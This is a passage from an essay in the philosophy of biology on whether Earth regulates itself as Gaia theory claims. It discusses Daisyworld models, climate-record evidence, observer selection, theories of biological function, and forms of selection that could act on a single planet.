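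Lenton and Lovelock also killed half the daisies at each level of brightness and timed the recovery. For most of the range, nearly two-thirds of the temperature change had disappeared after two cycles of the population equations. Just below a brightness of 1.35, the same recovery took 11 cycles, and at about 1.35, losing half the daisies killed the rest. The planet's temperature was much the same shortly before this point as at lower brightness, so a steady temperature was a poor guide to how much disturbance the system could survive.

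### What the model proves and assumes

Daisyworld shows that a planet can regulate its temperature without foresight and without competition between planets. Each daisy responds only to its own temperature, and nothing in the equations represents a desired state of the planet. Hermida and Okasha point out that the model contains no selection between biospheres, so its feedbacks are side effects of selection between individual daisies.

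Daisyworld also passes the self-correction test fairly easily. It reaches the same state from many mixtures of daisies and recovers when some of them die. Watson and Lovelock cut its feedback by giving the daisies the same albedo as the soil. These neutral daisies still grew or died according to the temperature but no longer affected it, and the regulation disappeared. However, the system holds constant the local temperatures of the two stands of daisies, neither of which is at the optimum, so it would be wrong to say even of the model that it aims to keep the planet at 22.5 °C.

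The main assumption of the Daisyworld model is that what helps a daisy locally also corrects the planet's temperature. A black daisy on a cold planet warms both itself and the planet. In their review *Daisyworld*, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) describe this as a special case that is not particularly common in the real world. A tree that removes carbon dioxide from the air, for example, cools the whole planet very slightly but benefits no more than a tree on another continent.

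Dawkins objected that daisies could cheat by saving the energy needed to make pigment while benefiting from the climate that others maintained. Lenton and Lovelock report that adding grey daisies with a 5 percent growth advantage does not shrink the range of regulation. The grey daisies spread when the planet is comfortable, but once the sun gets too bright, being white increases growth by more than 5 percent. This answers Dawkins for Daisyworld, where pigment benefits the daisy that makes it, but not for organisms that give up some of their own growth to produce effects that benefit everyone equally.

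The heat-exchange rule is also essential to regulation around a set point, according to Weber and Robinson's *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, which argues that the model's formulation largely decouples the planet's temperature from incoming sunlight. Because the heat-exchange parameter is fixed at 20, black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones, however bright the sun is. Wood and colleagues describe a simplified version by Inman Harvey, which changes the heat rule and the way daisies spread. In that version the planet still regulates its temperature, but it warms slightly as the sun brightens. A roughly steady temperature is therefore a more general result than the original model's cooling, which depends on the details of its rules.

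### Daisies that adapt

In the original model, every daisy always grows best at 22.5 °C. In real populations, plants that do better in the prevailing heat leave more offspring, so the optimum temperature should change. In *Darwinian Daisyworld*, Robertson and Robinson (1998) let the optimum shift towards the prevailing temperature, and the planet lost its ability to regulate its temperature. Once black daisies had spread, they adapted to the warmth instead of giving way to white ones. Robertson and Robinson suggested a trade-off between regulating an environment and adapting to it.

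Wood and colleagues also describe an earlier variant in which Ralph Keeling added a black plant that grew best at 33 °C. It displaced the black daisies, warmed the planet, and killed off the white daisies sooner than expected. The plant outcompeted its neighbours at every stage, but with nothing left to cool the planet, all life eventually died.

Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that Robertson and Robinson had allowed unlimited adaptation, so that life could flourish near absolute zero. Real organisms need liquid water and enzymes that work only within certain temperatures. Lenton and Lovelock therefore added an ideal temperature, set by physics and chemistry, and made growth slower the further a daisy's preference moved from it. With this limit, regulation returned. Wood and colleagues add that we should not expect organisms that can adapt perfectly to regulate their environment, since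 they have no need to.

The reply shows that regulation can survive some adaptation, but in a much weaker form. Lenton and Lovelock's later paper compares temperature changes on each version of Daisyworld with changes on a lifeless planet under the same small variations in sunlight. Their average for the original model corresponds to changes about a fifth as large as on the lifeless planet, compared with about 70 percent as large for the model with limited adaptation. Life lasts over a wider range of brightness in the second model, from 0.51 to 2.32, but largely because the daisies can tolerate a wider range of temperatures. A long history of life is therefore not good evidence of a well-regulated planet, since the organisms may have done much of the adjusting.

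Later models allowed both the daisies' colour and their preferred temperature to evolve. In one by Hywel Williams and Jason Noble, also covered by Wood and colleagues, the result depended on which trait mutated faster. If colour changed much faster than preferred temperature, the daisies held the planet's temperature near one value until the sun became too bright. The population then collapsed, and new species held the temperature near a higher value. The planet passed the self-correction test during each period but had no single target over its whole history.

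### Stabilising feedbacks on the Earth

Watson and Lovelock called the step from Daisyworld to the Earth "rather tenuous", but they sketched how a similar feedback might work. If the planet cools, barren polar regions spread and life as a whole becomes less active. Organisms then remove less carbon dioxide from the air, and the extra carbon dioxide warms the planet again.

The best-supported candidate for self-regulation is silicate weathering, which removes carbon dioxide faster when the climate is warm. Roots and microbes speed up weathering by breaking up rock, which releases phosphorus that they need. Lenton and Lovelock cite estimates that this biological effect has cut atmospheric carbon dioxide by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 and cooled the planet by 15 to 45 degrees. They think that faster biological weathering makes the feedback stronger.

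That last point depends on whether organisms weather more rock when the planet is too warm and less when it is too cold, not on the size of the cooling. Lenton and Lovelock suggest that this became true after plants spread over the land, because further cooling and loss of carbon dioxide then limited plant growth and therefore weathering.

We can also look for regulation in the temperature record without knowing what causes it, as Constantin Arnscheidt and Daniel Rothman did in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales* (2022). If nothing corrected the Earth's temperature, random influences would accumulate, and the typical temperature difference between two dates would grow as the dates moved further apart. A stabilising feedback stops that growth. Using climate records from the past 66 million years, Arnscheidt and Rothman found that temperature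 fluctuations did not grow over spans of 4,000 to 400,000 years, roughly the timescale on which silicate weathering should act. Over longer spans the fluctuations did grow, and they found no evidence that anything was damping them.

This is good evidence that the Earth corrects its temperature, and it doesn't depend on comparing the Earth with an imagined planet. But the timescale is too short to support Gaia's largest claim. Life has lasted for billions of years, and a feedback that restores the temperature over 400,000 years might return it to a value that drifts over longer periods. Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that tectonic or biological changes could cause this drift by altering weathering, in which case weathering sometimes disturbs the climate as well as steadying it. They conclude that chance may have helped keep the Earth habitable.

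Atmospheric oxygen also seems to have had a stabilising feedback. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) summarises a case by James Kasting and a co-author that oxygen stayed near 10 percent of its present level for much of the period between about 2.2 billion and 540 million years ago. Oxygen reacts with exposed rock, so weathering used it up faster when the air contained more of it. Organisms supplied the oxygen, but a chemical reaction with rock stabilised its level. This fits Lovelock's later view better than the original claim that life is in control.

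### When the planet changed state

Before that plateau, the air held almost no oxygen. Donoghue and colleagues put it at less than one part per million, even after some microbes had begun to release oxygen through photosynthesis. Between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, organisms caused an irreversible shift to an oxygen-rich atmosphere, which geologists call the Great Oxidation.

The rise in oxygen may also have upset the climate. The early air had contained far more methane, a strong greenhouse gas. Oxygen could have removed much of it and helped to bring on glaciations that reached low latitudes. Donoghue and colleagues suggest that the same may have happened when oxygen rose again towards the end of the period. According to *In Search for a Planet Better than Earth*, the long "Snowball Earth" episodes, when ice covered most or all of the planet, subdued the biosphere for millions of years.

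The Earth recovered from these glaciations, and the usual explanation is a feedback. Ice and cold nearly stop the weathering of rock, while volcanoes go on releasing carbon dioxide. The gas builds up until the greenhouse effect melts the ice. This self-correction came mostly from volcanoes and rock, and organisms may have helped to cause the glaciations in the first place.

Kirchner argued in 2002 that such cases are not exceptions, and that many biological processes that affect climate are destabilising. When soils warm, for instance, microbes break down dead matter faster and release more carbon dioxide, which adds to the warming. Ice cores show that carbon dioxide and methane were scarcer during the ice ages, when more of them would have counteracted the cold. Kirchner thought that biological feedbacks would probably amplify present global warming overall. Lenton and Lovelock accept part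 of this, saying that Daisyworld's feedback is much stronger than some short-term feedbacks on the Earth, which mostly amplify change.

These amplifying feedbacks are compatible with the damping that Arnscheidt and Rothman found, because they mostly act faster. A disturbance can grow for centuries and still be damped over a hundred thousand years. Whether life stabilises the Earth therefore depends on the timescale.

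Defenders of Gaia don't claim perfect stability. Lenton claims only a net trend towards greater habitability. He grants that life has sometimes destabilised its surroundings, and describes its regulation as at best less precise than an organism's. Lenton and Lovelock had earlier said that if the Earth regulates itself, we should expect long stable periods separated by rapid changes, like those in Daisyworld when its daisies appear and when they die out. The geological record does look like this, but so would the record of any system with several steady states that occasional large shocks push from one to another. The pattern is only weak evidence for Gaia theory, since both the stable periods and the breakdowns are counted in its favour.

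### Steady states and homeostasis

Part of the difficulty is that even a lifeless planet, with nothing anyone would call a regulator, recovers from some disturbances. Suppose dust from an impact blocks sunlight and cools the lifeless version of Daisyworld from 26.9 °C to 20 °C. When the dust settles, the planet absorbs more heat than it radiates, so it warms back to 26.9 °C. If something heats it to 35 °C, it radiates more heat than it absorbs and cools back to 26.9 °C.

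This is why Hermida and Okasha do not accept a steady state as evidence of homeostasis, even when organisms take part in it. Rocks and ocean currents also take part, and some "control" others in the sense that changing one changes another.

A lasting change separates the two cases better than a temporary one. When the sun becomes 20 percent brighter, the lifeless planet warms from 26.9 °C to 40.9 °C and stays there, because its steady state has moved. Daisyworld's temperature changes by less than 2 degrees, because the daisies alter how much light the planet absorbs. For the Earth, the equivalent evidence would be that something offset the Sun's brightening in response to warming. A long fall in carbon dioxide could have offset it, but the fall might also have had causes unrelated to temperature, such as the growth of continents. The geological record provides much clearer evidence that liquid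 water survived than of why carbon dioxide fell.

Hermida and Okasha also require that a homeostatic mechanism evolved because it helps the biosphere to survive. Otherwise, in their view, its stabilising effect is a lucky by-product. By this standard Daisyworld doesn't have homeostasis, although it holds its temperature better than many machines. I think it is clearer to keep that historical requirement separate from the self-correction test, which concerns only how the system behaves now.

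### Luck and observers

Even if the Earth has stabilising feedbacks, they may not be the reason it stayed habitable. To compare the roles of luck and feedback, Toby Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (2020), giving each a random set of climate feedbacks, some stabilising and some destabilising. He ran each planet 100 times, with different starting temperatures and random shocks, and counted a run as a success if the planet stayed habitable for three billion years.

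Both feedbacks and luck affected whether a planet stayed habitable. Planets differed in their chance of success, which they would not have done if only luck mattered. About 8,700 planets succeeded at least once, but around 8,000 of these did so in fewer than half of their runs, and around 4,500 in fewer than 10. If only feedbacks mattered, each planet would have succeeded in every run or in none. So most planets that stayed habitable once would probably have failed if their history had gone differently.

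Luck alone cannot explain the results either. Good feedbacks made success much more likely, although they did not guarantee it. If all 100,000 planets had been equally likely to succeed, each would have needed a chance of about one in 1,100 per run for 8,700 of them to succeed at least once. We would then expect no planet to succeed 10 or more times, but about 4,200 did.

Tyrrell's simulation shows that our only example, one habitable planet with a long history, is compatible with feedbacks that usually fail. We can't use the simulation to estimate how likely the Earth was to stay habitable, because Tyrrell chose the planets' feedbacks at random and did not model the Earth's own, and a different way of choosing them would change the proportion of planets that stay habitable. The simulation also does not distinguish biological feedbacks from chemical ones.

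Observers like us can evolve only on a planet that stays habitable for long enough, so we were bound to see a long habitable past, whether feedback or luck produced it. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, and Lenton refers to it as the weak anthropic principle. It makes the length of life's history weaker evidence for self-regulation than Lovelock and Margulis thought.

The long history is still useful evidence despite observer selection. In Tyrrell's simulation, at least 60 percent of all successful runs must have come from planets that succeeded 10 times or more, although such planets made up only about 4 percent of all planets. If observers are equally likely to appear in any successful run, most of them live on planets with unusually good feedbacks. They would be right to suspect that their planet has such feedbacks, though they couldn't conclude that it was never in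 danger.

Observer selection does not explain the damping that Arnscheidt and Rothman found, because we could also exist on a planet whose temperature wandered freely within a habitable range. Their result is therefore better evidence of regulation than the survival of life is, even though it covers a far shorter time.

### How far the Earth passes

The self-correction test best supports attributing a narrow goal to the Earth. The coupled system of rock, air, water and organisms tends to bring the Earth's temperature back towards its recent value over periods of up to about 400,000 years. The snowball episodes show that this correction has limits, but a system with limits can still pass the test. The case is weaker if the test also requires a separate signal, because the purely chemical part of weathering lacks one. Nobody has established how much of the correction depends on plants and microbes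 rather than on chemistry alone.

Oxygen meets the test for regulation over some long intervals, but at very different levels, and nothing reversed the transition between them. Treating today's 21 percent as a target that the planet has pursued since the Great Oxidation would therefore be a mistake.

The Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years, and feedbacks probably improved its chances, but the evidence does not show that it kept itself habitable. The temperature record shows no damping on the longest timescales, and a fair amount of luck would produce the same history. To support the claim of self-regulation, a defender of Gaia would need to find corrections over tens of millions of years or more and show that organisms caused them.

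## Selection as the test: functions and by-products

Even if someone showed that organisms had corrected the Earth's temperature over tens of millions of years, an evolutionary biologist could still call it an accident, because a record of corrections does not explain why the organisms do whatever steadies the climate. Similarly, a heart makes a thumping sound as reliably as it pumps blood, and doctors use the sound, but animals do not have hearts in order to make it.

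In 1973 Larry Wright, who also gave the plankton example, proposed a definition that separates the two effects. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Windscreen wipers, an example from *Function and Teleology*, are on a car because they clear water from the glass, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged that much of the next twenty years' work had refined Wright's idea, though some of the philosophers refining it denied doing so.

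The definition suits undesigned systems because it covers things with very different histories. A manufacturer fits wipers after foreseeing what they will do. Nobody foresaw what hearts would do, but animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than animals whose hearts pumped badly, so hearts exist today partly because they pumped. Selection explains the heart as the manufacturer's intention explains the wipers. Ernest Nagel objected that Wright had modelled biological functions on conscious human purposes, although natural selection is not an agent. The word "selection" can mislead in that way, but the explanation works without an agent as long as past pumping affected which animals reproduced.

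Wright's definition, however, covers too much. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices chlorine leaking from a hose and is knocked out by the gas before he can repair it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so by Wright's definition releasing gas is its function. Similar cases are easy to find in undesigned systems. If a marsh's mosquitoes drive away everyone who might drain it, the definition would make breeding mosquitoes a function of the marsh.

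Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by tying function to natural selection. In the philosopher David Buller's standard formulation, a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection at some point favoured the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect. The leak never spread at the expense of rival leaks, so it has no function.

This selected-effect account also makes sense of malfunction. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping is why selection favoured hearts. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains, a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood would, in Cummins's view, lack the function of circulating it, so it would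 not be malfunctioning. His account also allows a part to have a function in producing disease or death. Applied to the Earth, it would let plants have the function of keeping the climate mild when we explain mild periods, and of freezing the planet when we explain glaciations.

### Mayr's programs

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Ernst Mayr (1992) looked for the product of selection inside the organism. He called a process goal-directed if it owes its direction to a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it towards a goal. The program exists physically before the process begins, so a turtle can swim ashore to lay eggs without the future eggs causing the swim.

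Mayr called a program closed if the DNA contains complete instructions, as he thought it did for most insect instincts, and open if it leaves room for experience. A gosling, for example, inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns after hatching which object to follow. Mayr thought feedback merely made program-guided behaviour more precise. Neither a river flowing to the sea nor the marble in the bowl has a goal, because both move according to natural laws without any program.

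Nagel objected that we confidently judge that animals are pursuing goals even though we cannot observe programs, so our judgements must rest on something else. Okasha answers that how we recognise a thing can differ from what makes it that thing, just as people recognised gold long before anyone knew about atoms.

Nagel also doubted that Mayr could separate programs from ordinary natural law, and asked why uranium, which decays predictably, should not be called programmed to decay. Mayr replied that every lump of uranium follows the same law, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. He added that if predictability were enough, a falling stone that killed someone in the mountains would have been programmed to kill.

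*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* presents the knee jerk as Nagel's counterexample to the idea that control by a program is enough for a goal. Inherited wiring produces the kick, but the leg does not keep moving toward any goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes are goal-directed, such as the blink that protects an eye, while the knee jerk seemed to be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sound of the heart. He was probably wrong about the knee, since the same reflex helps to stop a standing person's leg from buckling. But his reply also shows that the program alone did not settle the matter, because he had to consider whether the kick had been useful in order to exclude it.

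A more damaging objection from Okasha is that the genome does not work like a program, because whether a gene is active often depends on a trigger from outside. He thinks Mayr's idea might survive if the program were replaced by an inner state that represents the goal.

Either version would make it hard for an undesigned system to have a goal. Plants and microbes contain DNA, but nobody has found anything in the Earth that encodes a target temperature, and the rules of a stock exchange do not encode a pattern of prices.

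### What a trait is for and what it aims at

Something can have a function without having a goal. Okasha points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure and not an activity.

An activity can have both a goal and a function, and the two may differ. The goal of the movement of Wright's plankton is a constant level of light. Its function is probably to avoid predators, though Wright thought it was to keep their oxygen supply constant. In a tank with lamps and no predators, the plankton would still follow the light without getting the benefit that explains why they do it.

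Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of a goal, but Okasha is less sure. Suppose a swallow flies south, reaches a warmer climate and therefore finds more insects. If finding insects helped its ancestors to reproduce, so did reaching the warmer climate, because that is how they found the insects. Selection favoured both effects, and which one we call the function is partly a matter of convention.

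A history of selection gives a trait a function, but it does not automatically give the trait's owner a goal, whether the owner is a swallow or the biosphere.

### The dance and the earthworm

A male bird of paradise performs a courtship dance that attracts both mates and predators. Hermida and Okasha use the dance to distinguish functions from by-products, since it evolved because of its effect on mates and in spite of its effect on predators. We can check this by imagining the dance without each effect. It would have spread more easily if it had never attracted predators, but it would probably not have spread at all if it had never attracted mates.

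By-products are harder to recognise when they are beneficial. Earthworms aerate the soil as they burrow, which increases the mass of microbes and the diversity of plants. Worms presumably burrow because burrowing helped earlier worms to survive and reproduce, whatever it did for the plants. The benefit to the plants is therefore a by-product, though a gardener might say it is what earthworms are for. This by-product affects a whole community, although selection acted on individual worms. The traditional objection to Gaia is that organisms' effects on the climate are by-products of the same kind, however much other organisms depend on them.

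Hermida and Okasha think a complete evolutionary history would normally settle whether an effect is a function or a by-product. The exception is an effect on a group that begins as a by-product of selection on the group's members and then influences which groups survive.

### Selection and sorting

Suppose selection in some species favours animals that leave their birthplace to breed, perhaps because this avoids inbreeding. Those species will occupy larger areas. If widespread species are less likely to go extinct, they will make up a growing share of the species that remain. A wide range began as a by-product of selection on individual animals, but it now helps explain which species exist.

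Not every difference in survival between species is due to selection among species. In an example from Hermida and Okasha, grey squirrels forage better than red squirrels and eventually drive them to extinction. This outcome is not luck, but it happens only because individual grey squirrels outcompete individual red ones. In the 1980s several biologists and philosophers called this species sorting, to distinguish it from true species selection.

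The members' properties always affect what happens to a group, so that effect can't show whether a group trait results from selection on groups or is a by-product of selection on individuals. An organism's survival depends on its cells in the same way, and nobody concludes that selection never acts on organisms. Hermida and Okasha use a better criterion from John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler, based on the covariance between a group trait and group fitness. This covariance is positive if groups with more of the trait tend to last longer or reproduce more. The test is whether selection on individuals explains it.

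It does for the squirrels, but not for the widespread species. A large range protects a species because a drought or an epidemic rarely reaches all of it, and this protection is separate from the advantage that each animal gained by avoiding inbreeding. Sexual reproduction may be another case of true species selection. Species that reproduce only asexually may die out sooner because they lack the genetic variation to cope with environmental shocks, even though an asexual female can multiply faster by producing no sons.

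### The criterion in numbers

Imagine three groups of ten animals, in which two, five and eight animals have some trait. The groups average 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 offspring per animal, so groups in which more animals have the trait have higher fitness. Two different arrangements could produce these averages.

In the first, the trait is being tall, as in an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober that Okasha (2004) discusses in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*. Tall animals leave four offspring and short ones leave two, whichever group they live in. In the second, the animals with the trait are lookouts who warn everyone of danger without any disadvantage to themselves, so all members of a group do equally well.

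| Animals with the trait | Group average | Offspring if tall / short | Offspring if lookout / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 2.4 | 4 / 2 | 2.4 / 2.4 |
| 5 of 10 | 3.0 | 4 / 2 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| 8 of 10 | 3.6 | 4 / 2 | 3.6 / 3.6 |

Someone who saw only the group averages could not tell these cases apart. Neither could someone who used a common method of measuring group selection, which relies on an equation by George Price:

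Δz̄ = E[Cov_W(*z*, *w*)] + Cov_B(*Z*, *W*)

Here *z* is 1 for an animal with the trait and 0 for one without it, and *w* is the animal's number of offspring divided by the population's average. *Z* and *W* are the group averages of *z* and *w*. The left side is the change in the trait's frequency due to selection. The first term on the right is the average covariance within groups, and the second is the covariance between groups.

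The second term is 0.04 for both the tall animals and the lookouts, even though a tall animal gains nothing from having tall neighbours. We therefore can't take the term as a measure of group selection.

Heisler and Damuth's solution is to estimate the effect of an animal's own trait and the effect of its group separately. For these examples we can write:

offspring = 2 + β₁*z* + β₂*Z*

For the tall animals, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0. Once we know an animal's height, knowing its group doesn't improve our prediction, so selection on individuals explains the whole covariance between groups. For the lookouts, β₁ is 0 and β₂ is 2, so an animal's own trait makes no difference, and selection on individuals explains none of the covariance between groups.

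The group effect can even outweigh a disadvantage to individuals. Suppose that lookouts in every group have 0.5 fewer offspring than their neighbours, but the benefit to the group is larger, so that β₁ is −0.5 and β₂ is 2.5. The group averages are the same as before. If offspring take after their parents, the proportion of lookouts still rises from 50 to about 50.8 percent, because the groups with the most lookouts produce the most offspring.

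These numbers are only evidence about causes, because groups with many lookouts might also live where food is plentiful, and the food could be raising their fitness. The examples measure a group's fitness by its members' offspring. For a species, the relevant measure may be how long it lasts, but the question of what explains the covariance is the same.

Hermida and Okasha conclude that a by-product of selection on individuals can acquire a function at a higher level. Selection on individuals then explains how the trait arose, and selection on groups explains why it persists. So critics of Gaia who argue that climate regulation began as a by-product must also deny that any higher-level selection has maintained it. Whether they can deny this depends on whether a single planet can undergo selection.

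### A body with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of him. The copy's heart pumps blood and keeps it alive, but the copy has no ancestors, so its heart has no function under the selected-effect account. Many people find this absurd. By the self-correction test, the copy's body has goals from the first minute, because it regulates its temperature and the water in its blood as well as Davidson's did. Its heart would also have a function in Cummins's view, and in that of Bigelow and Pargetter, who define a trait's function by how it is disposed to help its owner survive, not by its past.

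Defenders can reply as they do to a similar objection about William Harvey, who discovered in the seventeenth century that the heart circulates the blood. Harvey knew nothing of natural selection, so he can't have meant that selection favoured hearts for pumping. Millikan answers that "function" is a theoretical term in modern evolutionary biology, and that a theory of it need not match what people meant before Darwin. Neander answers that the theory should fit the concept today's biologists use. Either answer lets biologists set aside our intuitions about the copy, since they study organisms that have ancestors.

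The copy's brain and immune system could also acquire some functions of their own sooner on Justin Garson's version of the account. He counts selection among things that persist or disappear within one lifetime, as well as among things that reproduce.

I think the appeal to biological practice is reasonable for hearts but weaker for undesigned systems in general, because many of these are new. A group of AI agents that someone connected recently has no history of selection as a group, even if engineers selected each agent carefully. The group therefore has no goal under the selection test, however reliably it restores some outcome. That may be the right answer if we want to explain why the group exists, but it does little to help us predict what the group will do.

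### Traits that have outlived their use

A trait can also have been selected for an effect it no longer produces. Feathers may have spread first because they attracted mates, and later because they kept animals warm or helped them fly. If selection at any point in the past is enough to give a trait a function, a kiwi's tiny wings are still for flying, because its distant ancestors flew.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths independently proposed that a trait's function is the effect for which fairly recent selection has maintained it in the population. On this view, flight feathers are for flying, whatever they were first used for, and the kiwi's wings have lost the function of flight. Critics object that nobody can say exactly when the old function ended. This objection does not seem serious to me, since evolution is gradual and most biological boundaries are vague.

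Joshua Christie and colleagues raised a harder problem in 2022. Some traits help their owners only while they are rare. A new colour may protect an insect until predators learn to recognise it, then become a handicap as it spreads. The benefit would explain the colour's early spread but not its later frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Okasha argues that the problem is less severe if such populations usually settle at a stable equilibrium. Garson argues that citing a recent or partial contribution to fitness can be informative, even when the full explanation is more complicated.

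Finding evidence of past selection is a bigger practical difficulty. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued in 1994 that palaeontologists usually cannot tell what selection favoured in extinct animals, and so have to infer functions from how fossil parts would have worked. Biologists can at least compare an extinct animal with its living relatives. Anyone who claims that selection shaped the Earth's climate feedbacks needs evidence of selection that may have happened billions of years ago, and has no second biosphere to compare with ours.

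## Can a single planet be shaped by selection?

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
- Fitness differences: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: fitter parents tend to have fitter offspring.

If small-beaked finches leave more young than large-beaked ones, for example, and their young also have small beaks, then small beaks become more common.

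The Earth's biosphere seems to meet none of these conditions. There are no other biospheres in a population for it to differ from or do better than, and it has no offspring to inherit its traits. The organisms in it do meet them, but selection among organisms favours traits that help them leave descendants, even if those traits eventually ruin the climate.

Doolittle raised this objection in 1981, but since 2014 he has been trying to answer it. He and others have tried relaxing Lewontin's conditions and have looked for a population that might meet them.

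### Survival without reproduction

Doolittle's first answer was that selection does not need reproduction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 inhabited planets, half have a feedback that steadies the climate. Over each 100 million years, life survives on 90 percent of the planets with the feedback and 80 percent of those without it.

| Time | Living planets with the feedback | Living planets without it | Share with the feedback |
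|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 billion years | 174 | 54 | 76% |
| 2 billion years | 61 | 6 | 91% |

The feedback has become much more common among living planets, although no planet has reproduced or competed with another. This is persistence selection, in which a population changes because some members last longer than others. Hermida and Okasha accept it as a form of natural selection, although Godfrey-Smith regards selection without reproduction as a weak version of natural selection. Persistence selection makes a trait more common only by removing whatever lacks it, so it can't explain where the feedback came from. Doolittle replies that selection among organisms could produce the feedback as a by-product, and differences in survival among planets could then favour it.

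He also made the bolder claim that the reasoning holds even for one biosphere. A biosphere that has lasted a long time, he argued, has probably picked up features that help it last. Hermida and Okasha object that such a feature is an adaptation only if selection has made it more common, and nothing can become more common in a population of one.

Doolittle's reasoning does establish that a planet's survival can be good evidence of feedback. Suppose only one of the planets above had ever existed, with an even chance of having the feedback. If it still had life after two billion years, the numbers above would let us be 91 percent confident that it had the feedback. But its survival would not have produced the feedback. Arthur and Wilkinson, who are sympathetic to Gaia, likewise think that selection by survival in its simplest form is little more than the anthropic principle. They see more promise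 in the idea when the thing that survives also changes.

### A grove with no rivals

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard gives the example of a grove of quaking aspen. The best-known grove, Pando in Utah, covers about 40 hectares and is thousands of years old. Biologists count it as a single plant because all its trunks grow from one root system. Pando doesn't belong to a population of rivals, but it can still come to fit its surroundings.

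*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* explains how a grove can gradually improve. Old trunks die, and new ones sprout from the roots within 30 or 40 metres of existing trunks. Trunks last longer in good soil or out of reach of grazing animals, so the grove thickens in those places and thins where conditions are bad. This improvement would stop if new trunks could come up anywhere in the grove, because a good patch would then gain nothing from the trunks already there.

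Pando shows that one individual can adapt without competing against others like it. It can do this because its thousands of trunks come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions themselves. The trunks differ in position and survive at different rates, and each new trunk grows near an old one. If the Earth adapts in a similar way, it must contain parts that also come close to meeting those conditions.

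### The song and the singers

Doolittle's candidates for selection are the chemical cycles that pass nutrients between organisms and their surroundings. The modern nitrogen cycle has lasted for about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out its steps have changed a great deal. Doolittle's slogan is "it's the song, not the singer", where the song is the cycle and the singers are the microbes.

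When one microbe releases a chemical, it creates an opportunity for any other microbe that can use it. If a species dies out, another can take over its step in the chemical cycle, so the cycle keeps re-forming even though it has no offspring. Cycles that last also affect which genes last, because microbes that depend on a cycle would die out or evolve differently without it. Since a planet has several cycles, persistence selection may have a population to act on.

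The difficulty is deciding where one cycle ends and another begins. Two chemical routes that recycle nitrogen might be rivals, or they might be parts of a single cycle. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, suggest treating a route and the genes that drive it as a separate unit only if the route has its own effect on the climate or on global chemistry, and that effect changes how long the route lasts. They built a simulation to find out whether units of this kind could compete:

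1. A nutrient exists in three forms. Species A turns form 1 into form 2, and species B turns it back, which makes a short cycle.
2. Species C and D provide a longer route. C turns form 1 into form 3, D turns form 3 into form 2, and B again completes the cycle.
3. Some members of each species carry out its reaction and some do not. Those that do leave more offspring when the form they use is plentiful, and the rule is the same for all four species.
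4. The by-products of A and B combine and slowly work through a locked-up reserve, comparable to a frozen store of greenhouse gas. Once they have worked through all of it, the reserve escapes and the climate changes abruptly.
5. The new climate kills members of species C, which breaks the longer route.

When the climate changed 10 times more slowly than the populations, the short cycle displaced the long one. When it changed 20 times more slowly, with everything else the same, both cycles survived because the by-products never got through the reserve. Boyle and colleagues then ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of many settings. Strengthening the climate effect made displacement more likely, although it gave no genotype an advantage over others in its own species. The researchers take this as a sign that selection was acting on cycles and not just on genotypes.

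The harm to C required by-products from both A and B, so it was an effect of the cycle as a whole rather than of either species alone. This is the best reply to a sceptic who says that A and B simply poisoned C, which is ordinary ecology. However, Boyle and colleagues built the harm to C into the model. The simulation shows that selection between cycles makes sense as an idea, but not that it happens often. Using a separate model, they put the chance of all the necessary events occurring together at roughly 1 in 20, and they expect such selection only in rare upheavals. Their main example is the Great Oxidation, which they interpret as oxygen-based cycles displacing cycles that did not use oxygen.

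The winning cycle did not improve the simulated world either, since average nutrient levels fell when the longer route disappeared. Boyle acknowledges that selection between cycles maintains conditions that suit the surviving microbes, but not necessarily life as a whole. Doolittle thinks adaptations for the whole planet would require treating all the cycles as one larger unit. But as Hermida and Okasha point out, there is only one such unit, so the original objection applies again.

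### Trial and error over time

*Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) describes a process called sequential selection, which needs only one planet. The idea came partly from Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewired itself at random until its variables stayed in range. The homeostat had no way to recognise good wiring, which lasted because nothing triggered another change.

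Applied to the Earth, the process has four steps:

1. Organisms evolve some new ability that alters their surroundings.
2. If the change helps them, they multiply until their effect on the environment becomes harmful enough to limit their growth. The planet then settles into a stable state.
3. If the change is harmful and growth does not slow in time, conditions may approach the limits of what life can stand. In a snowball glaciation, for instance, life might survive only around hot springs.
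4. The survivors spread out again, and another trial begins.

Suppose only one state in ten is stable, and that stable states last 100 million years while unstable ones last 1 million. The planet will spend about 92 percent of its time in stable states, even though its chance of entering one never improves. Lenton and colleagues accept that sequential selection stops at whatever works and cannot refine it. The next stable state may be worse for life than the last.

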